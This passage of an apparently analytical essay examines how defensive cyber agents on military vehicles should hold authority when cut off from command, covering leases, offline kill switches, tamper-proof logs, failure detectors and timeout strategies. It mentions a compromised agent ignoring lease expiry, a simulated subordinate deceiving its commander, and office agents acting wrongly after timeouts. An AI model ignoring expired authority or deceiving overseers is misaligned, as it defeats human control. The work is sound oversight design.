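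The right length depends on what the lease is for. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, ten seconds was enough to bring the total load on the server within 5% of what a never-ending lease would give, and short leases meant short delays after a failure. A ten-second lease on authority would be useless to an isolated agent: Blue-17 spent almost that long waiting for replies. The lease has to outlast the isolation. If J is the longest loss of contact the commander wants to cover and r is the time between renewals, the link may fail just before a renewal is due, so

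T ≥ J + r + d + ε.

A term of 13 hours and 1 minute is enough to cover a 12-hour loss of contact with hourly renewals, if d is at most 30 seconds and the clocks drift apart by 0.01% (about 5 seconds over 13 hours). But a commander who wants to withdraw the authority just after a renewal must wait 13 hours and 1 minute to be sure it has expired.

Leases also depend on accurate clocks. An agent whose clock runs slow keeps using authority that has expired by the node's clock, whereas one whose clock runs fast only gives up its authority early. Gray and Cheriton's design requires at least a known limit on clock drift, with the term sent as a duration. Their guarantee excludes "Byzantine" failures, in which a component misbehaves in arbitrary ways, and malware that controls the clock can cause such a failure. The agent should therefore count the term on a hardware timer that other software cannot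 reset. A compromised agent could still ignore the expiry of its lease, so the other systems on the vehicle should check the lease before they accept its commands.

An agent that has to transmit a renewal request can give away its position. In Gray and Cheriton's method for widely shared files, the server avoids such requests by periodically broadcasting an extension to every client. A vehicle under radio silence could receive such a broadcast without revealing itself. Each broadcast would need a signature and a time of issue so that an adversary cannot replay an old one, and the node would have to assume that every agent had received it.

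### Should authority change with time out of contact?

A lease shrinks an agent's authority over time, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that jamming should not change what the agent may do. There are decent reasons for shrinking it, since the agent's information ages, its uncorrected mistakes accumulate, and the chance that someone has captured the device rises. Others would let authority grow, because malware may gradually get around containment and help looks less likely to come after a day of silence. Fixed authority is the easiest to predict, and a jammer gains nothing by waiting, but on its own it never lapses, even if the vehicle carrying the agent is stolen.

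A rough calculation shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the link is down for 24 hours. Contained malware still does 2 units of harm an hour, and uncontained malware does 100. Containing a harmless program by mistake does 1 unit of harm an hour. As in the earlier example, deletion does 45 units of harm when the malware is real and 70 when the adversary has planted bait. The rules that change do so six hours into the outage.

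| Authority over time | Real malware | Bait | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks: contain for 6 hours, then only record | 12 + 100 = 112 | 6 | 112 |
| Fixed: contain throughout | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| Grows: contain for 6 hours, then delete | 12 + 45 = 57 | 6 + 70 = 76 | 76 |

Fixed authority has the smallest worst case here until the isolation reaches 38 hours, when the contained malware has also done 76 units of harm. After that, growing authority does better. Long isolation is therefore a good reason to expand the agent's authority, but elapsed time is a poor trigger because the jammer controls how long the isolation lasts. A better trigger is evidence that containment is failing, such as the suspended program starting again, which the agent can observe without the link. The grant can allow the agent to take a stronger step on that evidence from the first minute, whether or not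 it can reach the node.

Shrinking the agent's authority is safest when it applies only to the few destructive entries in the table. When the lease runs out, the agent can no longer delete files or reinstall firmware, but it can still contain attacks. A jammer who waits 13 hours then gains relatively little, and a lost vehicle does not keep the power to delete software for months.

### Directive 3000.09

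The best-known American policy on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, does not apply to these agents. It was first issued in 2012, and the current text, revised in January 2023, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" in its first section.

The directive is still a useful comparison because the version in force before the revision addressed lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. These weapons attack only targets that a person has chosen. The Department of Defense required that, if communications degraded or failed, they not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not previously selected. They could still engage the targets already chosen. This is fixed authority in the sense used above, because losing contact did not change the list of permitted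 targets.

The same version allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, though not to select humans as targets. There is a similar case for letting a cyber agent contain malware on its own vehicle, because its actions have limited reach and must be fast. The analogy breaks down on supervision, because an isolated agent has no remote supervisor.

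The 2023 revision defines an operator as a person, although its new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Some readers took the revision as a retreat from human control. It still lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications as possible causes of failure. Even before the revision, the policy did not require a person to approve each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in it, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

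### The Five Eyes and NCSC guidance

The 2026 guidance on agentic AI is more relevant but poorly suited to isolated agents. The Five Eyes agencies were thinking mainly of systems built on large language models, and they advise organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Defending a military vehicle is high-risk and sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging in July, calling agentic AI a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but it still wanted humans to approve high-impact actions and autonomy to expand only as confidence grows.

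Three of the joint recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners break down without a link. The agencies want a central service to check the agent's authority at every request, credentials for high-impact actions to be issued only when needed, and uncertain agents to stop and pass the matter to a person. An isolated agent can reach neither the service nor the person, so if it followed these recommendations literally, an attacker could disable it by jamming its link. A copy of the authority table on the device would let the agent check its authority offline, but an attacker could then exploit a stale "allow" decision after circumstances have changed, a risk the agencies also describe. A lease limits how stale the decision can get. The agencies themselves suggest expiry timers and a recorded chain of grants when one agent delegates to another.

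It is less clear whether an authority table counts as the "prior human approval" that the agencies require for high-impact actions. A commander who signs a table approves a class of actions in advance. But the agencies describe approval checkpoints for steps such as system resets and deleting critical records, which suggests that a person must review each case. On that stricter reading, the firmware entry meets the requirement because the crew must agree, but the deletion entry meets it only if the file is not a critical record.

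Britain's NCSC published interim advice in August 2026 that sorts deployments by people's role in them. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three arrangements: a person in the loop approves actions before they happen, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a system with people out of the loop runs without human review. Losing contact can move an agent from having a person on the loop to having people out of it, without anyone deciding that it should. The NCSC recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is stricter and requires government agencies to keep a person in or on the loop. An agent cut off in an uncrewed vehicle cannot meet that requirement, but one in a crewed vehicle might if the crew have a display they can understand and a control that works.

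The NCSC also warns organisations not to rely on prompting alone, because long-running agents may lose important constraints when they compress their working context. This could happen to an agent built on a language model during a long isolation, when nobody can repeat its instructions. The authority table should therefore sit in a separate, simpler program that holds the credentials and blocks any action the table does not allow.

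### A kill switch with no signal

The US Army requires both a kill switch and an undo function for Project Griffin. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner adds that this may mean restricting the agent's network access and cutting it off from the model it runs on. Neither step would stop a jammed agent with its model on board, because it is already running without network access.

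A remote kill switch cannot stop an agent that its signal cannot reach. Suppose a faulty agent quarantines one harmless program every ten minutes. A supervisor who notices the first mistake and stops the agent within five minutes limits the damage to that one program. If the agent cannot be reached for 12 hours, it quarantines 72 programs.

The obvious fix is to reverse the signal, so that the agent runs only while it keeps receiving permission. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, and it is a lease that leaves the agent with no authority when it expires. It stops the faulty agent, but it also lets a jammer turn off a healthy one by blocking the permission.

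Limits that work on the device are more useful. The agent could be allowed, say, three quarantines per isolation, after which it could only suspend processes. The faulty agent would then quarantine 3 programs instead of 72. An adversary could use up the quarantines with bait and then send real malware, but the agent could still suspend it. A short delay before each destructive action would give a crew member time to cancel it, which would preserve part of Griffin's design, in which the switch stops pending actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. A separate monitoring program on the vehicle could apply such rules, for instance by revoking the agent's power to quarantine if a critical service fails just after the agent acts. Isolation affects the undo function less than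 the kill switch, provided that the agent stores on the device what it needs to restore the earlier state.

### Who answers for the action

People must be accountable for what the agent does, because the agent cannot be. The NCSC advises organisations to decide before deployment who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. When the agent is isolated, the people assigned to monitor and stop it can do neither, so more of the responsibility falls on whoever approved its authority.

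The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates them to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive doesn't bind cyber agents, but its approach suits them too. Suppose an isolated agent deletes a genuine navigation file. If the table allowed the deletion and the agent met every condition, the commander who signed the table should answer for accepting that risk. If the agent ignored a condition, the people who built and tested it are first at fault. If it met the conditions only because someone had loaded an outdated list of known malware, the maintainers should explain why that list was loaded. If the enemy planted bait that led to the deletion, the enemy caused the loss, but the commander must still show that the risk was reasonable.

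Granting authority in advance works only if the commander understands what they are approving. A general grant to "defend the vehicle" leaves the agent to decide what the commander approved. The commander can weigh and refuse a specific entry in a table of permitted actions, such as "delete a file that exactly matches known malware, if a clean replacement is on board". Each grant should record who gave it, which host it covers, under which conditions it applies and when it expires.

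The record of the agent's actions also has to stay intact while the agent is out of contact. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents contribute to a decision, fragmented logs can make it hard to find the cause of an error or the person responsible. They recommend that a person review any request to delete logs, and that agents run where they cannot write to the logs. On a vehicle, a separate component therefore has to record what the agent does, on storage that neither the agent nor the malware can alter.

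## Recognising that the command node is out of reach

Even with fixed standing authority, an agent needs to know whether it can reach its command node. It may ask a reachable node for approval to go beyond its authority table, but waiting for approval from a node it can't reach only gives the malware more time.

### What silence can mean

The command node may be slow, destroyed, jammed or captured, or its commander may have ordered radio silence. It may also be working normally while the network loses the agent's request or the reply. In the scenario from De Lucia and colleagues, Blue-17's neighbours received its request, but their replies did not arrive in time. Blue-17 could not distinguish this from its request never having arrived.

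Data centres have the same problem. Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, points out that an observer that receives no message cannot tell from the silence alone whether the message was delayed or lost, the network has split, or the far end has failed. If a link fails at time t₀ and the observer notices at time t₁, it acts on a false picture of the network for t₁ − t₀. When an expired timeout is the only evidence, that period is at least as long as the timeout, but other evidence, such as a receiver losing the carrier signal, can shorten it. Borrill, who is promoting a new network protocol, wants systems to record an unfinished exchange as "in doubt" and look for corroboration instead of declaring a failure when the timeout expires. That is also a sensible default for an isolated agent, which can act on the absence of authenticated messages without assuming a cause.

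### The two generals problem

The agent and the node cannot remove the doubt by confirming every message, as the two generals problem shows. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a version in which two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of the enemy. They win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not move without knowing that General B got the message, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge it in turn, and so on.

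The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered. With no messages, B doesn't know about the plan. Now assume that k messages are never enough, and suppose that k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must also attack whether or not it arrives. So k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

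An agent can still obey an order, because one authenticated reply is enough to convey it. The result matters when the agent and the node have to act together. Suppose the node should switch a vehicle to remote navigation at the moment the agent disconnects the infected navigation host. No number of acknowledgements guarantees that both actions will happen, so the vehicle could end up with no navigation. It is better to choose steps that are safe even if only one side takes them, such as starting the remote service first and leaving it running.

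Randomness can reduce the risk that participants disagree about whether to act, but the risk falls slowly as message rounds are added. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, study an algorithm in which one participant rolls an R-sided die and sends the result with its messages over R rounds. Each participant keeps a count of how far confirmation has progressed (whether it knows the plan, knows that the others know it, and so on) and acts only if its count is at least the number rolled. The counts never differ by more than one, so the participants disagree only if the roll equals the higher count, and the probability of that is at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk when the adversary can block any message. With ten rounds the risk can be as high as 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 100 rounds.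 The algorithm also assumes that the adversary cannot read the die roll.

### Heartbeats and failure detectors

Finding out whether the node is there is an easier problem. The usual method is the heartbeat, a short message that the node sends at regular intervals. A program called a failure detector watches for heartbeats and flags the sender as possibly failed when one is overdue. In this "push" method, the agent only listens, so it can maintain radio silence. In the "pull" method, the agent sends probes and waits for replies, which tests the link in both directions but requires the agent to transmit.

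A heartbeat is weak evidence that the agent and the node can exchange messages. It tests only the path from the node to the agent, and it is short. Suppose the network loses 30% of packets at random and Blue-17 splits its request into ten segments. Seventy per cent of heartbeats will arrive, but without retransmission the whole request will arrive only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). The node could help by including in each heartbeat the number of the last request it received from that agent.

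Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), judge failure detectors by two properties. In their strong forms, these are:

- **Completeness:** eventually, every working process permanently suspects every process that has crashed.
- **Accuracy:** no process suspects another before it crashes.

A detector can be complete by always suspecting every process, or accurate by never suspecting any. It cannot be both when there is no limit on how long a message can take, because a crashed process then looks the same as a very slow one. Chandra and Toueg therefore also define a weaker property, eventual accuracy, which allows false suspicions as long as they eventually stop. In practice, a detector can approach this by lengthening its timeout after every false suspicion. On a contested network, an adversary can exploit this by delaying heartbeats to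 make the agent wait longer, so the timeout needs an upper limit.

Chandra and Toueg design their algorithms so that a faulty detector can stall a decision but never cause a wrong one. This fits the rule that losing contact should not widen a defensive agent's authority. When an older system called Isis wrongly suspected that a process had crashed, it instead forced the process to crash, which made the suspicion true.

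Engineers designing for a battlefield need more than a guarantee of "eventually", so they measure how long a detector takes to notice a real failure and how often it raises a false suspicion. With a shorter timeout, a detector notices failures sooner but raises more false suspicions. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) compared 13 detectors on PlanetLab, a research network, and found none that was best everywhere. When detectors had up to half a second to notice a failure, a detector called 2W was the best choice in 12 of 16 combinations of network condition and accuracy measure. It uses a short history of delays to catch sudden changes and a long one to track what is normal. Under tighter time limits, the best choice depended much more on the conditions. The PlanetLab tests did not include jamming, so a designer would need to repeat the comparison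 on recordings from the radios the agents will use.

### The phi accrual detector

Most detectors give a yes-or-no answer. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed one that outputs a level of suspicion, φ (phi), which rises as the silence continues:

φ = −log₁₀ P(t),

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P(t) is the probability that the gap between two heartbeats is longer than t. The detector estimates P from a window of recent gaps, which it assumes to follow a normal distribution.

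Suppose the gaps have a mean of 1 second and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. A silence of 1.6 seconds is three standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a longer gap is 0.00135, so φ is about 2.9.

| Silence (seconds) | Probability of a longer gap | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.023 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.00135 | 2.9 |
| 1.8 | 0.000032 | 4.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.00000029 | 6.5 |

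The node sends about 3,600 heartbeats an hour, so an agent that suspects the node is out of reach at φ = 2.9 will be wrong about five times an hour even when the connection is working normally. Waiting another 0.2 seconds, until φ reaches 4.5, reduces this to about once every nine hours, if the model is right.

φ measures how unusual the silence would be if the node and the link were both working, not the probability that the node has gone. To estimate the probability of a real loss of contact, the agent also needs to know how common such losses are, and on a contested network that depends on the enemy.

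The main advantage of φ is that one detector can trigger different responses at different thresholds. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a master computer that stops sending new jobs to a silent worker at a low threshold, reassigns its unfinished jobs at a moderate one and removes it from the list at a high one. A defensive agent might try a second channel at a low threshold and record a loss of contact at a higher one. The *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* in Apache Pekko, a current toolkit for distributed software, applies the same formula with a configurable threshold.

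### Lost heartbeats and jamming

The formula has a weakness even without an enemy, because it models late heartbeats but not lost ones. In the example, losing one heartbeat produces a silence of about 2 seconds. Under the formula, a silence that long should occur once in 3.5 million gaps, but if the network loses 1% of heartbeats, it will occur about 36 times an hour.

Hayashibara and colleagues ran into this problem when they sent 5.8 million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan over a week in 2004. A threshold of φ = 8 should mean one false suspicion in 100 million, but single lost heartbeats kept causing false suspicions until the threshold reached somewhere between 8 and 12. The network lost only 0.4% of the heartbeats, but the losses came in 814 bursts, the longest of which lasted about two minutes and included 1,093 consecutive heartbeats. If losses had been independent, a run of four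 would have occurred about once in 13 years.

Jamming presumably makes bursts of missed heartbeats more common, because a jammer that blocks one heartbeat will probably still be transmitting when the next is due. If the network loses 30% of heartbeats independently, the probability of missing five in a row is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so an agent might reasonably take five misses as proof that something serious has happened.

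Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, use a standard model of burst loss in a simulation of drones defending an area. The link alternates between a good state, in which it loses nothing, and a bad state, in which it loses 90% of messages. At each step a good link turns bad with probability 0.15 and a bad one recovers with probability 0.3. The link is therefore bad a third of the time, and the average loss is still 30%. To lose five messages in a row, it must be bad at the start, stay bad for four more steps and lose a message at each of the five:

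(1/3) × 0.7⁴ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7%.

That is almost 20 times the figure for independent loss. For ten misses in a row, the ratio is about 800. The average loss rate is therefore a poor basis for judging a long silence, and the agent must account for how losses cluster. These figures come from a simulated link, and a real jammer may behave quite differently.

A patient adversary can also corrupt the detector's estimate of normal gaps. If it disrupts the link gently until the gaps have a mean of 2 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, φ does not reach 2.9 until the silence has lasted 5 seconds. The agent should therefore keep a baseline from before the mission and treat a large departure from it as a warning in itself.

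### Telling the causes apart

A better detector only improves the agent's judgement that contact is lost. To find out why, the agent needs evidence of other kinds.

A second channel, such as a satellite link alongside the radio, helps most if it shares as little as possible with the first. If the node responds over the satellite link, it is running and the fault is in the radio link. If it responds on neither channel, the node itself may be down, but malware on the agent's own device could also be blocking both.

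Like lease broadcasts, heartbeats need a signature and a time of issue, so that an adversary cannot replay old ones. The node should also number them, so that when messages resume the agent can tell whether the node had stopped sending or the network had lost messages. If the last heartbeat was number 102 and the next is 160, the node kept sending and the network lost 57 heartbeats, but if the next is 103, the node had stopped sending.

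An agent can detect a nearby jammer by measuring the radio noise at its own receiver. But jamming disrupts reception, so a jammer close to the command node can block the agent's requests while the agent still receives every heartbeat and measures normal noise. A jammer that transmits only when a heartbeat is due may barely raise the average noise level. The node can make heartbeats harder to target by varying the intervals between them according to a secret schedule shared with the agents. The agent should then measure a heartbeat's lateness from its scheduled time.

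Finally, the agent can check whether its peers are also receiving nothing from the command node. This is easy between agents on the same vehicle, because they can use the internal network. In one of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested, each machine's heartbeats include its list of suspects and an estimate of how stable its links are. A machine with a poor connection can then compare its list with that of a better-connected one. However, a compromised peer could report falsely on what it has received.

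The table shows what an agent would typically find in each case.

| Cause | Second channel | Heartbeat numbers | Noise at the agent | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow node | Slow | No gap, but late | Normal | Also hear it late |
| Node destroyed | Silent | Never resume | Normal | Hear nothing |
| Node deliberately quiet | Silent | Resume without a gap | Normal | Hear nothing |
| Jammer near the agent | May work | Gap | High | Nearby peers hear nothing |
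| Jammer near the node | May work | No gap, but requests go unanswered | Normal | Also get no answers |
| Agent out of range | May work | Gap | Normal | Peers elsewhere hear it |
| Malware on the agent's device | May fail too | Gap | Unreliable | Hear it |
| Captured node, still answering | Works | No gap | Normal | Hear it |

While the command node is silent, none of these checks can show whether it was destroyed or went quiet deliberately. The agent can tell only if it already has the schedule for radio silence or if the node sent a signed notice beforehand.

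An agent built to look for enemies may give too little weight to limited radio range as a cause of lost contact. When Ullah and colleagues limited the drones' radio range, without any jamming, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a drone's task arrived.

### The captured node that still answers

A captured command node that keeps answering passes every check in the table. Its captors hold its keys, so its signatures are valid. Its heartbeats arrive on time with the right numbers, φ stays low, and the peers also hear from it. Even a perfect failure detector would not suspect it, because Chandra and Toueg consider only crashes, in which a process stops and does not recover.

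Checking a message's form does not protect against false content. In one condition of the drone simulation, a compromised defender shifted an intruder's position in its reports but left the identity, speed and time of observation correct. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 episodes, because the rule for accepting reports considered only which observation was newer. In this simulation a subordinate deceived its commander, but a captured command node could deceive an agent in the same way if the agent checked only signatures, numbers and times.

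A captured node is in one respect more dangerous than a silent one, because it can approve actions that the agent's authority table forbids, such as wiping a host. Any order that goes beyond the table should therefore need a second signature, made with a key that the node does not hold. The vehicle's crew or another command post could keep that key. If another command post keeps it, a jammer can prevent approval by blocking either link, but the agent then stays within its table.

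## Setting how long to wait for an answer

Even when an agent has a fair idea of whether its command node is reachable, it still has to set a timeout for each question, which is the longest it will wait for a reply before taking its next step. The timeout should depend on how useful the answer would be and on what the malware can do in the meantime. When it expires, the agent takes the best step its authority table already allows, which may be to leave a suspended process suspended.

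### Transfer-of-control strategies

The most useful theory comes from research on office software. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published 2002) studies agents that can hand a decision to a person and later take it back. Most earlier systems chose once between asking a person and acting alone. These agents instead follow a planned transfer-of-control strategy, which sets out who gets the decision, in what order and for how long.

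In their notation, a letter stands for a decision-maker and the number after it is a time limit. H(5)A means that the agent gives a human five minutes to decide, then decides for itself if no answer comes. A strategy can also include D, an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting that the decision is about.

Blue-17 follows the strategy C(2.78)P(7)A, where C is the command node and P is the two peer agents. The strategy has no D, although the step Blue-17 finally took under A, redirecting the malware's traffic to a decoy, would have served as one. The notation also omits that Blue-17 could go on listening for the command node while it waited for its peers, because Scerri and colleagues consider only one decision-maker at a time.

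To compare strategies, a designer needs four inputs:

1. Decision quality: how good each party's decision is likely to be, allowing for the cost of its mistakes.
2. Response probability: how likely each party is to answer by any given time.
3. Waiting cost: the harm that builds up while nobody decides.
4. Actions that buy time: how much each one reduces the waiting cost, and what it costs to take.

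For an agent that asks the node, waits until time T and then acts alone, the expected utility in slightly simplified form is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_node − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_agent − W(T)].

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by T, Q_node and Q_agent are the expected qualities of the node's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the total loss from waiting until t. The integral covers replies that arrive in time. The other term covers cases in which the agent decides alone, after incurring the loss from the whole wait.

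The equation assumes that the agent can act the moment it stops waiting. Blue-17 takes two more seconds, so it would do better to prepare its own response while it waits.

### Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed this approach after a simpler one failed in their office. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday. Ten people used it heavily between June and December 2000. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was late, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give presentations.

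The early version of Friday, a software agent that acted for its user, learned from the user's past answers which decisions to make alone and which to pass on. When it passed a decision on, it waited indefinitely for the user to answer. Colleagues wasted time in a meeting room because the absent person's Friday was still waiting for a reply.

The team then added a fixed timeout of five minutes, making the strategy H(5)A. Performance improved, but the agents made some dramatic mistakes once they ran around the clock. One agent got no answer within five minutes and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another, also after a timeout, volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give.

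Five minutes was a poor limit for most of these decisions. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device and two days when the question was whether to give a talk. The value of an answer also varied, because Friday's judgement was about as good as the user's on some questions and roughly ten times worse on others. H(5)A does badly when the gap is that large. A defensive agent with a single timeout would have the same fault, because it would wait as long for advice about a media player as about the navigation system.

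The replacement was a planner based on a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent moves between states with probabilities that depend on its actions, and each action brings a reward or a penalty. A single meeting had 2,800 states, defined by factors such as who controlled the decision, whether the user had replied, where the user was and how much time remained. The planner worked out the best action for every state in advance, taking later consequences into account.

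If nobody answered, Friday might now wait and then postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, where the older version would have had to guess. The planner also counted the harm of a wrongful cancellation as a reason not to cancel without an answer, and it stopped Friday from delaying meetings endlessly. An earlier Friday had delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The planner favoured one long delay and effectively ruled out a fourth delay.

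Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings and did not repeat the earlier catastrophic mistakes. They still made errors, mostly by asking the user a few minutes too early. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the users were the developers' own research group and there was no controlled comparison. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on what went wrong, also reports lessons about privacy and social norms, which matter less on a jammed vehicle.

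For a small meeting with the user in the office, Scerri and colleagues calculated an expected utility of 14.8 for acting alone, 41.9 for asking and then acting, and −277 for waiting without limit. With the user away from the department, the figure for waiting without limit fell to about −60 million, because they assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. For a large meeting that an absent user would have attended only passively, asking first had no higher expected utility than acting at once.

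In 70% of randomly generated problems with between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy involved transferring control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, the agent did best to give that party a brief chance to decide and then act itself.

An agent on a small device may not need a planner. One of Friday's tasks was to choose a speaker by auction. Conditions in that task varied so little that three lines of code implementing "ask, then act" closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full planner. Where conditions do vary, a designer can compute the strategies before deployment and store them.

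Electric Elves users could also forbid actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, and the planner chose the best strategy from those that remained. An authority table can limit a defensive agent in the same way. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes transfer-of-control strategies for today's AI agents and adds that the models behind these strategies must cover reversibility, permissions and whether a person is available. Availability is the hardest of these to determine for an agent that has lost contact.

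### When to stop waiting

The expected-utility equation leads to a simple rule. Let G be the gain from the node's better decision, Q_node − Q_agent, and assume that it stays constant. If the agent waits a moment longer than T, a reply may arrive, which is worth G, but the cost of waiting goes on rising. Differentiating the equation with respect to T gives

dEU/dT = p(T) × G − S(T) × w(T),

where w(T) is the cost per second of waiting at time T. Dividing by S(T) turns p(T) into h(T), the chance per second of a reply given that none has come so far. The agent should therefore keep waiting as long as

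h(T) × G > w(T),

and stop when the left side falls to the level of the right.

If neither rate ever changes, the best timeout is either zero or infinite. Suppose an answer gains 20 and waiting loses 2 per second. If the node answers at a rate of 1 per second, the expected gain from waiting is 20 per second, which exceeds the loss. This is still true an hour later, so the agent should wait indefinitely. If the node answers at a rate of only 0.05 per second, the expected gain is 1 per second, and the agent should not wait at all. Scerri and colleagues reach a matching result, that an agent that has handed over a decision under these conditions should never take it back.

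The same mathematics applies to waiting for a bus. *Walk versus Wait* (2008), by Chen, Kominers and Sinnott, examines whether a traveller should walk or wait for a bus that runs at unpredictable times. Morton's *A Note on Walking Versus Waiting* (2008) shows that waiting for a while and then walking is rarely the best plan. If the chance of a bus arriving in the next minute stays constant or rises, the traveller should either leave at once or wait until it comes. Waiting and then walking makes sense only when that chance falls with time, for instance when the bus was due a minute ago and may already have gone.

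Silence usually makes a reply less likely for an isolated agent, because each second without an answer makes it more likely that the link is down. A finite timeout can also be right because waiting becomes more harmful over time. Suppose the link is certainly working and the node answers at a rate of 1 per second, but the malware keeps copying itself, so the harm from waiting starts at 2 per second and doubles every second. It reaches 20 per second after 3.3 seconds, and the agent should stop waiting then.

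If a message takes half a second to reach the node and return, no reply can arrive in that time, so an agent that applied the rule literally would give up immediately. Morton shows that a crossing point is the worst time to give up if the chance of an arrival is rising there. The agent should ignore the unavoidable delay when it looks for the stopping point, but count it as time spent waiting when it decides whether to wait at all.

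### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A live link delivers an answer at a rate of 1 per second, and a dead link never delivers one. The gain from the node's decision is 20 units, and each second of waiting subtracts 2 units. Before asking, the agent estimates an 80% probability that the link is live, based on the kinds of evidence it uses to recognise a loss of contact.

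The chance per second of a reply equals the current probability that the link is live. The agent should stop waiting when 20 times that probability has fallen to 2, which happens when the probability reaches 10%. The probability starts at 80%, so the odds of a live link must fall from 4:1 to 1:9, a factor of 36. Each second of silence divides the odds by e (about 2.72), so the timeout is the natural logarithm of 36, or about 3.6 seconds.

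If the agent starts with a 20% belief that the link works, the odds are 1 to 4 and need to shrink only by a factor of 2.25, which takes 0.8 seconds. An agent that already doubts the link should therefore stop waiting much sooner, even though the answer would be just as valuable.

In general, with a starting probability q, a reply rate r on a live link and a constant waiting cost w, the best timeout is

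T = (1/r) × ln[ q/(1 − q) × (rG − w)/w ],

or zero if rG is no greater than w or the quantity in square brackets is below 1.

At 80%, waiting up to 3.6 seconds is worth 12.6 units more than acting at once, while at 20%, waiting up to 0.8 seconds is worth only 0.7 units more.

A designer could easily set the timeout far too long by choosing the break-even point, after which waiting does more harm than good on average. In the 80% case, that point is 36 seconds, ten times the best timeout, and an agent that waits that long loses the whole benefit of asking. Morton points out that Chen and colleagues solved for the break-even wait in the bus problem, not for the wait that minimises the journey time.

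At the example's loss of 2 units per second, Blue-17's 9.78 seconds of waiting would lose 19.6 units, almost the full value of a correct answer from the node. Waiting 2.78 seconds for the node was reasonable when the link had an 80% chance of being live, but after that long without an answer the chance would have dropped to 20%. If a jammer that blocks the node also blocks the peers, Blue-17 starts its second wait with a 20% chance of being able to reach them. If a peer's advice is worth 5 units, since a peer knows less than the node, the formula gives a timeout of zero, but Blue-17 waits 7 seconds. The longer wait would make more sense if the peers were on a separate local network that the jammer could not reach.

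### Containment buys time

Suppose the agent contains the suspected malware before it asks, and this reduces the loss for each second of waiting from 2 units to 0.2. It should then wait until the probability of a live link falls to 1%, which takes 6.0 seconds if the probability starts at 80%.

| Starting probability that the link is live | Timeout without containment | Timeout with containment | Benefit of containing first |
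|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 s | 3.2 s | 2.6 units |
| 50% | 2.2 s | 4.6 s | 3.5 units |
| 80% | 3.6 s | 6.0 s | 3.0 units |

The last column shows the largest loss the agent should accept from containment if containment is only meant to buy time. Buying time helps most in the middle row, because extra time is of little use if the answer will come soon anyway or will never come. Scerri and colleagues found a similar pattern for postponing a meeting, which helped most when the user was neither very likely nor very unlikely to respond.

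Containment gives an agent more time to wait by slowing the build-up of harm, whereas postponing a meeting moves the deadline, after which the pressure builds up as before. Containment fits both of the extensions that Scerri and colleagues suggested for their model, which were other stop-gap actions and reversible decisions that an agent could make at once and a user could later undo.

The difference matters most when the command node relies on people. Suppose an operator takes a minute on average to answer, with the other numbers unchanged. Without containment, each second of waiting loses 2 units and gains at most a third of a unit in expectation, so the agent shouldn't wait at all. With containment, the best timeout from a starting point of 80% is about 59 seconds, which gives the operator a chance to take part in the decision.

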